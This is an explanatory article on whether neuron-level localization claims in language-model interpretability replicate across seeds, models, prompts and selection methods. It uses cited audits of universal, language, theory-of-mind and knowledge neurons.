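# How often neuron-level localization claims survive replication on other models and prompts

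## What does a neuron-level localization claim say, and what would replicate it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Many of its findings about language models are localization claims, which hold a small, named set of the model's parts responsible for a behaviour, such as recalling a fact, making one up or refusing a harmful request. The most fine-grained claims are about single neurons. For example, researchers have reported "knowledge neurons" for particular facts and "hallucination neurons" for invented answers. Such claims matter for safety work because a developer who knew which few neurons drive a behaviour could monitor or alter them without retraining the model. But each claim is initially based on particular models, a particular set of prompts and a particular search method, and replicating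 it means changing one of these and repeating the test.

### Neurons and the parts around them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, often called the feed-forward layer). For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and every head and MLP block computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel. Because each part only adds to the sum, an early layer's contribution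 can influence any later layer.

Attention heads bring in information from other token positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time, and its output has a simple form. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that enters the block, then, leaving out constant bias terms,

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i).$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Its input weights $\mathbf{k}_i$ and its output vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ stay fixed after training, but its activation $a_i$ changes from prompt to prompt. To compute $a_i$, the block multiplies the input by $\mathbf{k}_i$ and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. (In many recent models $a_i$ is a product of two such expressions, but the sum keeps its form.) So a neuron can only add more or less of the fixed vector $\mathbf{v}_i$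 to the residual stream.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the usual way of reading this formula. The vector $\mathbf{k}_i$ acts as a key that matches some pattern in the input, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the value that the match retrieves. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same reading to neurons involved in arithmetic. This reading appeals to anyone who wants to localize a behaviour because, if one key matches "the capital of France" and its value favours "Paris", the fact has a specific location in the model.

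Neuron-level localization is difficult because models have so many neurons. The block's width $m$ is typically four times the length of the residual vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In an example from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), a model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons adds 30,000 weighted vectors for every token, only a few of them with high weights. The models that Li and Subramani studied, with roughly two to four billion parameters, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, but only 234 to 1,188 components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). A claim that names 50 neurons in such a model selects about one in five thousand.

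### How researchers choose the neurons

The method that needs the least compute compares neuron activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour with activations on prompts that do not, and keeps the neurons that differ most. But a neuron can be very active and still have little effect on the output, because its output vector is short or because later layers cancel its contribution.

A sparse probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a behaviour, such as refusal, from the model's activations. A penalty during training pushes most of its weights to zero, so the prediction rests on a handful of neurons, which become the located set. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many different probes can reach the same accuracy on the same activations while picking out different directions in them. An accurate probe shows that the behaviour can be decoded from these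 neurons, but not whether the model uses them.

Attribution scores estimate how much each neuron affects a chosen output. To compute them, a researcher needs a pair of prompts and a measure $M$ of the behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses "The book on the table" (the clean prompt, $x_1$) and "The books on the table" (the corrupted prompt, $x_0$), with $M$ as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. The simplest score multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how steeply $M$ rises as the activation increases from its value at $x_0$. If the researcher compares the activation with zero instead of with its value on another prompt, the score becomes gradient times activation.

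One gradient describes the slope at one point, and models are not straight lines. Suppose $M$ stays flat until the activation passes a threshold and then climbs. The gradient at the start is zero, so the neuron scores zero, though moving it all the way would change the answer. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along the straight path from one embedded prompt to the other:

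$$I(a_i) = \big[a_i(x_1) - a_i(x_0)\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x_0 + \alpha(x_1 - x_0)\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, researchers average the gradient over evenly spaced steps. Wu and colleagues proved that this can rank two contributions in the wrong order, because it weights every step equally even though the activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their alternative, conductance, multiplies each step's gradient by the actual change in activation over that step. A replication therefore has to either use the same formula or vary it deliberately.

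Direct intervention replaces the estimate with an experiment. Ablation removes a neuron's contribution by setting $a_i$ to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to another fixed or sampled value. Activation patching copies the activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect as the output measure with the corrupted activation in place, minus the measure on the untouched clean run:

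$$S_i = M\big(x_1;\ a_i \leftarrow a_i(x_0)\big) - M(x_1).$$

Other researchers patch in the opposite direction, putting the clean activation into the corrupted run and recording how much of the behaviour returns. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the choice between two output measures, such as probabilities and the raw scores behind them, can reverse the ranking of the important parts. Ablation and patching can also give conflicting results. Both take a lot of compute because every part needs its own run on each prompt, so testing 300,000 neurons on 1,000 prompts would take 300 million runs. Researchers usually use attribution scores to choose a shortlist, then test it with interventions.

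### What "located in these neurons" can mean

The methods support claims of different strength. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Their running example is refusal. If activations predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal can be decoded from them. If altering those activations changes the rate of refusal, then the alteration works on the prompts tested, but the altered part may not be *the* refusal mechanism and the effect may not hold on a new jailbreak.

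It helps to divide claims about neuron sets more finely. In a hypothetical case, a researcher studies a model that refuses 60% of a set of borderline requests, finds 20 neurons in it, and calls them refusal neurons. The researcher doesn't know that these neurons raise the probability of apologetic wording.

| Claim about the set | Test | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons predict the behaviour | Predict refusals on held-out prompts from the activations | 90% of predictions correct |
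| Changing them changes it | Double their activations | Refusals rise from 60% to 75% |
| They are necessary | Ablate them, and ablate random sets for comparison | 59% with the set ablated; 58% to 61% with random sets |
| They are sufficient | Hold all other neurons at a baseline | Refusals fall to 3% |
| They are specific | Measure other behaviours under the same ablation | Apologies in customer-service letters fall from 80% to 30% |
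| No other set would do as well | Search again, excluding these 20 | Another 20 neurons raise refusals to 74% |

Refusals tend to open with an apology, so the neurons' activity predicts refusal. Activating the neurons forces an apology, which often leads the model to refuse. Without them, the model refuses just as often but more bluntly, and the neurons alone cannot recognise a harmful request. A paper that ran the tests in the top two rows would have reported true results, but a reader who took "refusal neurons" to imply the claims in the remaining rows would have been wrong about all of them.

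The order of the rows is only rough. A set can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has another way to produce the same output. A high attribution score doesn't guarantee necessity either. In one task in Li and Subramani's study, the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Ablating the neurons selected by attribution score for this task did not change the model's accuracy on it.

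In practice, researchers can't prove that a set of neurons is unique. There are about $10^{91}$ ways to choose 20 neurons from 300,000, so at best they can show that the searches tried so far have found no alternative.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "necessary". Li and Subramani measure how much more the average accuracy over many prompts drops when they ablate the set than when they ablate a random one. Joshi and colleagues use the word only for the counterfactual claim that a particular output would have been different without the neurons, which they say requires a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes. A successful ablation can meet the first standard without meeting the second, stricter one.

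Loose wording is common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used language that allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports, most often by describing an intervention result as "the circuit" or as what the model "encodes". The figure is uncertain. Language models did most of the annotation, excluding conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%, and an automated rerun with the same annotating model gave 41.9%. It also measures only wording, so the underlying findings may be sound. But when a claim is loosely worded, replicators have to decide what it means before they can judge whether it held up.

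### Which part of the experiment changes

The mildest replication repeats the search on a new sample of the same prompts. Méloux and colleagues do this by bootstrap, building 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original one and rerunning the whole search on each. Only the sampled prompts differ between runs, but this can still change which parts are found. A part's importance score is an average over prompts, whose individual scores often differ widely, so a small shift in the average can move the part across the cutoff for inclusion.

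Rewording keeps the task but changes the template, the fixed wording around the names or facts. If the model answers the same question with different neurons after rewording, the original claim applied only to the original phrasing. A new task dataset goes further by replacing the content, for example with facts from another domain or harmful requests from another collection. This tests whether the neurons are involved in the behaviour in general or only in the original examples.

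Retraining the model from another random seed keeps the architecture and training data but changes the random numbers from which training starts. The two runs don't literally share "the same neurons", because a neuron's number within its layer is arbitrary. Reordering the terms of the sum for $\mathbf{y}$ doesn't change the block's output, so neuron 1,204 in one run has no special tie to neuron 1,204 in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes this point about attention heads and proposes five other ways to match parts across models. Two parts may perform the same function, sit at a similar relative depth, appear at a similar stage of training, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights. He treats performing the same function as the minimum requirement. A replication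 on a second seed therefore tests a more general claim than the original, that models trained this way develop some small set of neurons with this role.

Moving to another model family changes the architecture, the training data and often how text is split into tokens, all at once, so a successful replication is impressive and a failed one is hard to interpret. The result can also be mixed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-examined, on open models, an earlier finding that a model writing rhymed verse represents the planned rhyme word at the line break before it. The replication had to reconstruct the intervention strengths and baseline probabilities because the original had not published them. It reproduced the shape of the intervention's effect, but no probe recovered the planned-word features at the line break. The study therefore reports that it reproduced the curve but not the mechanism.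 The "changing them changes it" claim in the table above carried over to new models, but the account of what the model represents, and where, did not.

The last option is to change the selection method but keep the model and the prompts. Li and Subramani did this with two attribution methods, integrated gradients and a related method that replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed backwards through the layers. For the same task in the same model, the two methods selected neuron sets with a mean overlap of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

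### Measuring overlap, and comparing with chance

That scale is the Jaccard index, the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose a search and its repeat each select ten neurons, and six appear in both. Together they select 14 different neurons, so the index is 6/14, or about 0.43. This is lower than the 60% of each search's neurons that also appear in the other, because the index counts the unshared neurons from both searches. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.16 means that they share about 28% of their members, and an index of 0.8 means that they share about 89%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit (a proposed subset of parts and connections that carries out a task) stable.

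What counts as a low index depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 300,000 will almost never share any, so an index of 0.1 between sets of that size would be far above chance but still a poor replication. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of the same model's neurons would score about 0.05 by chance. The index also doesn't measure what the neurons do. Two sets with no neurons in common may steer the model equally well, in which case a score of zero refutes the claim that the set is unique but not the weaker claims. A high score can also come from a method that makes the same mistake every time.

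Tests of function need a different comparison. Ablating almost any large enough group of neurons will damage a model somewhat, so a drop in accuracy proves little until one knows what a random group would have cost. This is the job of a control set. Li and Subramani draw theirs at random from outside the selected set, matched in number and in type of part, and define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with control ablated} - \text{accuracy with set ablated}}{\text{accuracy with nothing ablated}}.$$

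If ablating the selected neurons lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and ablating the control neurons lowers it to 72%, necessity is (72 − 50)/80, or 0.275. If ablating the control neurons instead lowers accuracy to 52%, necessity is 0.025, and the same 30-point drop is no evidence of localization.

Zeroing the same number of control neurons is not a sufficient comparison if the search favoured strongly active neurons. Zeroing a large activation disturbs the residual stream more than zeroing a small one, whatever the behaviour, and only a control with activations of similar size would rule out this explanation. Claims that a neuron predicts a label also need to be tested on new prompts. Among 300,000 candidates, some neurons will track any label across a few hundred prompts by chance, and new prompts will expose most of them.

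### No overall replication rate exists

Nobody has measured how often neuron-level localization claims replicate across the field. Joshi and colleagues included replication status in their annotation scheme but report no rate. In *Mechanist* (2026), three AI systems each tried to reproduce the same 16 recent interpretability papers, and human experts and language models scored the 48 attempts. The scores measure how reliably the systems carried out the experiments, not whether the papers' claims were right.

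Part of the reason is that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments, and replications and negative results are scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private correspondence, as Lan and colleagues observe. Some outcomes would also be hard to count. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly correct and that their methods made their results not comparable. The evidence on how often claims survive replication therefore comes from individual audits. Each uses its own models, prompts and standard of success, so a percentage from one audit cannot be generalised to the field.

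## Do located neurons recur in other models?

Researchers have to judge whether a neuron recurs in another model by its behaviour, either which text activates it or how its output affects the model's predictions. Someone who has found 20 refusal neurons in one model can't look up the same layers and numbers in a second, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

### Matching neurons between training runs

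In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of recurring neurons in GPT-style models. They compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium (an early OpenAI language model) with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. They then repeated the comparison on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia-160M, a small open model built for research. This is about the easiest test of recurrence, since also changing the data or the architecture should only make matches rarer.

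The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through every copy and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For each neuron in the first copy, they computed its correlation with every neuron in another copy and kept the highest value. Each model has 98,304 neurons, so comparing one pair of models requires nearly 10 billion correlations.

A high best match doesn't show that two neurons correspond. If two layers hold similar information, their activity will be correlated even when no single neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by replacing the second model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in the same layer. The mixtures carry much the same information but don't line up with individual neurons. A neuron's score is its excess correlation,

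$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_{j}\,\rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_{j}\,\bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of four other copies, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with real neuron $j$ in copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. If a neuron's best real matches average 0.8 and its best mixtures average 0.2, it scores 0.6. The study counted neurons above 0.5 as universal.

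In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or just over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Neurons that had a good match in one copy usually had one in all the others, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled one exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied almost the same score to five GPT-2 Small models. Late in training, 5.71% of neurons passed at a cutoff of 0.5, but 11.33% passed at 0.4 and only 2.41% at 0.6. The score also counts only one-to-one matches. If a single neuron has a role in one model and three neurons share that role in another, the role has recurred but the neuron may count as missing.

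### What the recurring neurons respond to

To find out what the universal neurons had in common, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests. Each measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation is explained by a property of the token, such as whether it contains a digit. The most common family is unigram neurons, which activate on one particular word or word fragment and are mostly in the first two layers. A subclass responds to single letters, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron. Other families depend on the previous token (whether it contained a comma, for instance), the position in the text, or grammatical features such as plurals and negation. Some respond to topics, including medical writing and places in Canada or Japan.

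Most of these are fairly shallow properties of the text. None of the families corresponds to a particular fact, an invented answer or a refusal, the behaviours that localization claims in safety research tend to be about. Nobody trained these models to refuse anything, so the lack of a refusal family isn't evidence against refusal neurons. But if about 99% of a model's neurons have no close counterpart in a copy that differs only in its random seed, a list of 20 neurons probably won't carry over one by one, unless the search happened to favour the universal ones.

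Localization might favour universal neurons, the ones that recur across models, because they have large weights, are inactive on most text and occasionally activate very strongly. This pattern is what one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. The activations of other neurons typically follow a rough bell curve.

Nandan and colleagues examined checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps to see when the matches form. The share of universal neurons rose only from 4.74% to 5.71%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The matches therefore appear early and mostly last, so they are unlikely to be accidents of a single checkpoint.

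Their ablation results are harder to interpret. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly changed very little. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because the others make up about 94% of the total, and removing them would eliminate nearly everything the MLP blocks contribute. It is safer to conclude that universal neurons matter, especially early ones, and that their importance relative to other neurons is unknown until someone repeats the experiment with random sets of the same size as the universal set.

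### An audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) repeated four kinds of experiment on 17 open models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. The experiments cover concepts, numbers, languages and geography, and come from research that looks for parallels between language models and brains. Each kind had produced striking results in individual models. For every experiment, they chose neurons and settings on one part of the data and scored them on another, made interventions equally strong across models, and compared the results with random or shuffled controls.

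The concept experiment tested steering, in which a researcher adds a vector for a concept such as Paris to the residual stream and checks whether related words become more likely. Steering worked at every size of Qwen3 model, but its effect showed no significant trend with size when Wu, Zhao and Chen scaled the vector to each model and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts. The confidence interval is still consistent with a moderate rise. When the vector was added at a fixed raw strength, the effect grew steadily with model size, which made steerability look like an ability that emerges with scale. However, the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual vector's, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative strength of the steering differed between models.

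Single neurons did worse than these vectors. Forcing the most concept-selective neuron to a high activation degraded the text without bringing up the concept. The neurons were also less selective on held-out data. In one representative model, the average activation for the concept was about 6 standard deviations above the average for other text on the data used to pick the neurons, but about 2 on held-out data. The paper describes this as roughly halving, though the rounded figures imply a loss of two thirds. Several concepts fell below the level that the same search reached for meaningless pseudo-concepts. Some loss is normal when a search picks the best of very many candidates.

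In the number experiment, the models read "The number is n" for values of n from 1 to 40. In all 17 models, the best neuron tracked the number well on held-out values, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.98. The audit also checked for a kind of neuron found in animals, which responds most to one preferred number and less to its neighbours, giving a bell-shaped curve. The answer depended on the selection rule. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found no bell-shaped neurons, and could not have, because a neuron that peaks at 20 rises over the first half of the range and falls over the second, so its linear correlation is close to zero. Ranking by the fit of a quadratic curve, which can bend, found bell-shaped neurons in every model, though their share of the 30 best neurons ranged from zero in most Qwen models to 43% in Llama-3.1-70B.

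A neuron that detects the token "17" could be mistaken for a number neuron, so the audit also compared each bell-shaped neuron's response to digits with its response to spelled-out numbers. The two curves correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for random neurons. The correlations were lower in most Qwen models. Some bell-shaped neurons therefore seem to track magnitude in some model families, but it isn't safe to assume that any given model represents numbers this way.

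Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for language-selective neurons in 17 models. In each model, they ranked neurons by gradient times activation on 32 Chinese and 32 English sentences, zeroed the top fraction for one language, and measured the loss on 12 held-out sentences in each language. Zeroing the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Those five models therefore showed a double dissociation, in which each of two lesions mainly damages its own function. Neuroscientists use this pattern as the standard evidence that two functions are separate.

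The table shows one model of roughly similar size from each family. Among these five, only Ministral's English selectivity is distinguishable from zero.

| Model | Chinese selectivity | English selectivity | Bell-shaped share of top 30 number neurons | Digit–word correlation | Map fit (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.9 | −0.5 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.8 | −0.7 | 23% | 0.65 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
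| Ministral-8B | +6.8 | +1.1 | 17% | 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +4.6 | +0.2 | 23% | 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.47 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +4.6 | −0.7 | 27% | 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.61 |

A weaker test, whether the sum of the two selectivities is positive, succeeded in all 17 models. This shows that the Chinese and English sets affect the two languages differently, but a strong Chinese result alone can make the sum positive. In Llama-3.1-70B, Chinese selectivity was +8.8 and English selectivity was −4.2, for a sum of +4.6. Removing the "English" neurons seemed to hurt Chinese more than English, though the difference was within the margin of error.

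Even the contrast between Chinese and English depended on the ranking method. In nine of the models, the audit also ranked neurons by how much more active they were on one language than on the other. With this ranking, Chinese and English selectivity were each significant in seven of the nine models. The paper calls this a flip, but neither language came out ahead. With only a dozen test sentences per language, modest differences between models are also uncertain.

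The geography result was the only one that looked the same in every model. A linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to the residual stream) predicted the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from the tokens of their names. It explained between 43% and 68% of the variation on held-out cities, and close to none when the labels were shuffled. As Wu, Zhao and Chen point out, this experiment involves no choice of neurons and no intervention, so it avoids most of the problems that could affect the other three. For the same reason, it shows only that the information is present somewhere in the residual stream vector, which isn't a localization claim.

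### Language neurons under other selection rules

The audit's language result is easier to understand alongside the research that introduced language neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron has an activation above zero on Wikipedia text in seven languages. They rescaled the seven rates so that they sum to one, giving $\tilde p_j^{\,k}$ for neuron $j$ and language $k$, and computed the entropy, which they call LAPE (language activation probability entropy):

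$$\text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_{k} \tilde p_j^{\,k} \log \tilde p_j^{\,k}.$$

A neuron active equally often in all seven languages has an entropy of about 1.95, compared with about 0.47 for one active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in every other language. The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they are active often enough in some language.

Zeroing the neurons for one language mainly damaged that language in models from several families, including LLaMA-2, BLOOM and Mistral. GPT-4 graded the largest LLaMA-2 model's written answers out of 10. Its French answers scored 4.19 normally, 4.22 with random neurons zeroed and 2.50 with the French neurons zeroed. But zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, so the French neurons were necessary for normal performance in French, but they weren't the only neurons whose removal caused this damage.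 Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

English was already the exception in that model, where the method found 836 English neurons and roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues speculated that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer neurons dedicated to English.

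*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers a different explanation. The selection rule counted only activations above zero, so it missed neurons whose values are mostly negative but differ clearly between languages. The study instead compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language and selects neurons for which one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with the rest. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it found have a negative average activation on English text. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons with their average from other languages did no measurable damage to English. Doing the same to the newly selected English neurons raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.47.

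This study also used a control that ablation experiments often lack. The researchers chose random neurons from the same layers and moved each one by as many standard deviations as the selected neuron it was matched with. Loss rose by an average of 0.013 for the random neurons and 1.198 for the selected ones, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the effect.

Chinese gave the opposite result. Replacing the neurons specific to Chinese did almost no damage, because 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, most often Japanese. Replacing the 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24 and on Japanese by 0.92. So in Llama-3.1-8B, the audit found selective neurons for Chinese but not English, while this study found them for English but not Chinese. The comparison isn't exact, since the audit used the instruction-tuned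 version of the model and a different intervention. But the choice of languages probably explains much of the disagreement about Chinese, because a neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese looks specific to Chinese when the only other language tested is English.

The two selection rules also chose mostly different neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 and the newer rule 2,972, with 989 in common (a Jaccard index of 0.15). The shared neurons were the most specific: intervening on them did about 200 times as much damage to the targeted language as to the others. The ratio was about 75 for neurons that only the newer rule chose and 5 for those that only LAPE chose. Agreement between methods therefore seems to be a useful filter, although each method finds effective neurons that the other misses.

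Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, had also found largely separate sets of neurons when they compared LAPE with a rule based on each neuron's highest activations. They tried to use language neurons to improve a model's performance in languages with less training data. Altering the neurons' activations didn't help consistently, and fine-tuning them gave results similar to fine-tuning random neurons. In Llama 3.1, zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on a sentence-reasoning test only from 80.5% to 79.8%, even though zeroing language neurons made the model clearly worse at predicting text. In question answering, zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons reduced exact answers in Chinese from 56% to 33%, but zeroing the other rule's Chinese neurons reduced them only to 55%. A claim that the Chinese neurons are necessary would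 thus depend on the selection rule and the task. Mondal and colleagues suspect that many of these neurons also have other functions.

The neurons may detect a language's script more than the language itself. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote sentences from languages such as Hindi and Chinese in the Latin alphabet and repeated the LAPE search in Llama and Gemma models. The words and grammar were the same, but the sets of neurons for the original and rewritten text typically had a Jaccard index below 0.3. The rewritten text also shared almost no neurons with English. Shuffling the words changed the sets much less, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap often stayed above 0.7. A set that a paper labels as Hindi neurons may therefore consist largely of neurons for Devanagari, the usual script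 for Hindi. Either kind of neuron would activate on ordinary Hindi text, so replications on more ordinary text, even in many models, could not show which label is right.

### Theory-of-mind units in 20 models

Results are similarly mixed for a more abstract ability, theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain imaging to look for it in 20 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. They gave each model short stories that require reasoning about minds, such as one where someone's keys have moved while they were out, and control stories that don't, such as one about an outdated bus schedule. They selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total. These units are single entries in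 each transformer layer's output vector, not neurons in the sense used here, but the logic of the claim is the same.

The study used eight versions of this procedure, called localizers, which differed in their stories and statistics. The researchers selected units using 90% of the stories, then tested whether those units still distinguished mind-related stories from controls in the remaining 10%. They did this for ten different splits. Localizers based on moral intentions and on economic games, and one that pooled all the stories, succeeded in at least nine splits. Two others succeeded in at least eight. Stricter versions, which required a unit to respond more to every type of mind-related story than to every type of control, succeeded in five to seven. A coding error left one localizer without a result. These rates measure consistency across stories within the same model. The study found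 new units in each of the 20 models, so only the procedure's success recurred across them.

Units that responded consistently were not necessarily causally important. Averaged over all models and localizers, zeroing them lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about implied meaning, but so did zeroing the same number of units that did not respond to the distinction. On the scale of the study's statistical model, performance on theory-of-mind tasks fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in the control. Only three of the eight localizers found units whose zeroing lowered performance more than the control did on both kinds of task, and for one of the three the difference was marginal. The three did not include the moral-intentions localizer, which was among the most consistent on new stories.

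The effects weren't clearly specific either. The average damage to tasks about implied meaning wasn't reliably greater than the damage to general language tests. In follow-up tests on selected models, zeroing the units impaired tracking of objects in a story about as much as it impaired theory of mind. The evidence supports the modest claim that many models have units that respond to mind-related stories and contribute somewhat to answering questions about them, but not that a separate theory-of-mind module recurs from model to model.

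### Five ways to share a mechanism

So whether a finding "replicated in another model" depends on what was supposed to be the same. Trott calls the five kinds of match described earlier functional, positional, developmental, relational and configurational. A replication can succeed on one and fail on another.

Trott tested whether attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token develop at the same time and in the same position across models. The study covered nine seeds of Pythia models at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 16 checkpoints from each training run. The heads appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every run, though slightly earlier in larger models. The growth curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. The heads' position was much less predictable. In the smallest model they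 emerged in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and consistency between sizes was low. A researcher who looked for such a head at the same layer and number in another seed would often not find it, though that seed had a similar head elsewhere.

The test is limited because it identified heads by where they direct attention, without checking what they contribute to the output, and because attending to the previous token is about as simple as a mechanism gets. Trott argues that this simplicity partly explains the regularity, since a mechanism is more likely to recur if it operates directly on tokens and obviously helps to predict the next one. His main example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat whatever followed it. Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and stages of training,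 working with the same kind of partner head. By contrast, "refusal" and "theory of mind" are human categories, and training may not favor a separate component for either.

Gurnee and colleagues examined what activates each neuron and which tokens its output vector makes more or less likely. From about the middle of GPT-2 Medium onward, a growing number of neurons promote a coherent set of tokens, such as years. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress such a set become much more common. This progression was nearly identical in all five seeds, although only about 1% of individual neurons had a close match. It was also largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The claim that late layers contain neurons that suppress particular sets of tokens has therefore held up across seeds, sizes and two model families, whereas a claim about a specific neuron, such as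 neuron 945 in layer 23, applies to one training run.

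## Did knowledge neurons hold up?

Researchers have probably re-examined knowledge neurons more than any other neuron-level claim about language models. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model's recall of a single fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, depends on a handful of neurons. Later studies repeated the search for such neurons with other behaviours, wordings and models, and tried to edit facts by changing the neurons it found. The results support a weaker claim than the name "knowledge neuron" suggests.

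### The original experiments

Dai and colleagues worked with BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words. Their version has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, for a total of 36,864. They took their prompts from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates that express the same relation in different ways. They dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 27,738 facts and 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation.

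For each prompt, they scored every neuron at the blank with a version of integrated gradients. Instead of moving between two prompts, they moved one neuron's activation from zero to its actual value $\bar a_i$ and averaged the slope of the right answer's probability $P$ over 20 steps:

$$\text{Attr}(a_i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 P'(\alpha\,\bar a_i)\, d\alpha .$$

The researchers then shortened the list with two thresholds. For each prompt, they kept only neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. From these, they kept neurons that passed the first threshold on more than 70% of the fact's prompts. They reasoned that rewordings share a fact but not their grammar or vocabulary, so this step should remove neurons for grammar or vocabulary. For each relation, they then adjusted the 70% in steps of five percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The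 final average was 4.13. Because the procedure fixes the small size of the sets in advance, that size is not a finding.

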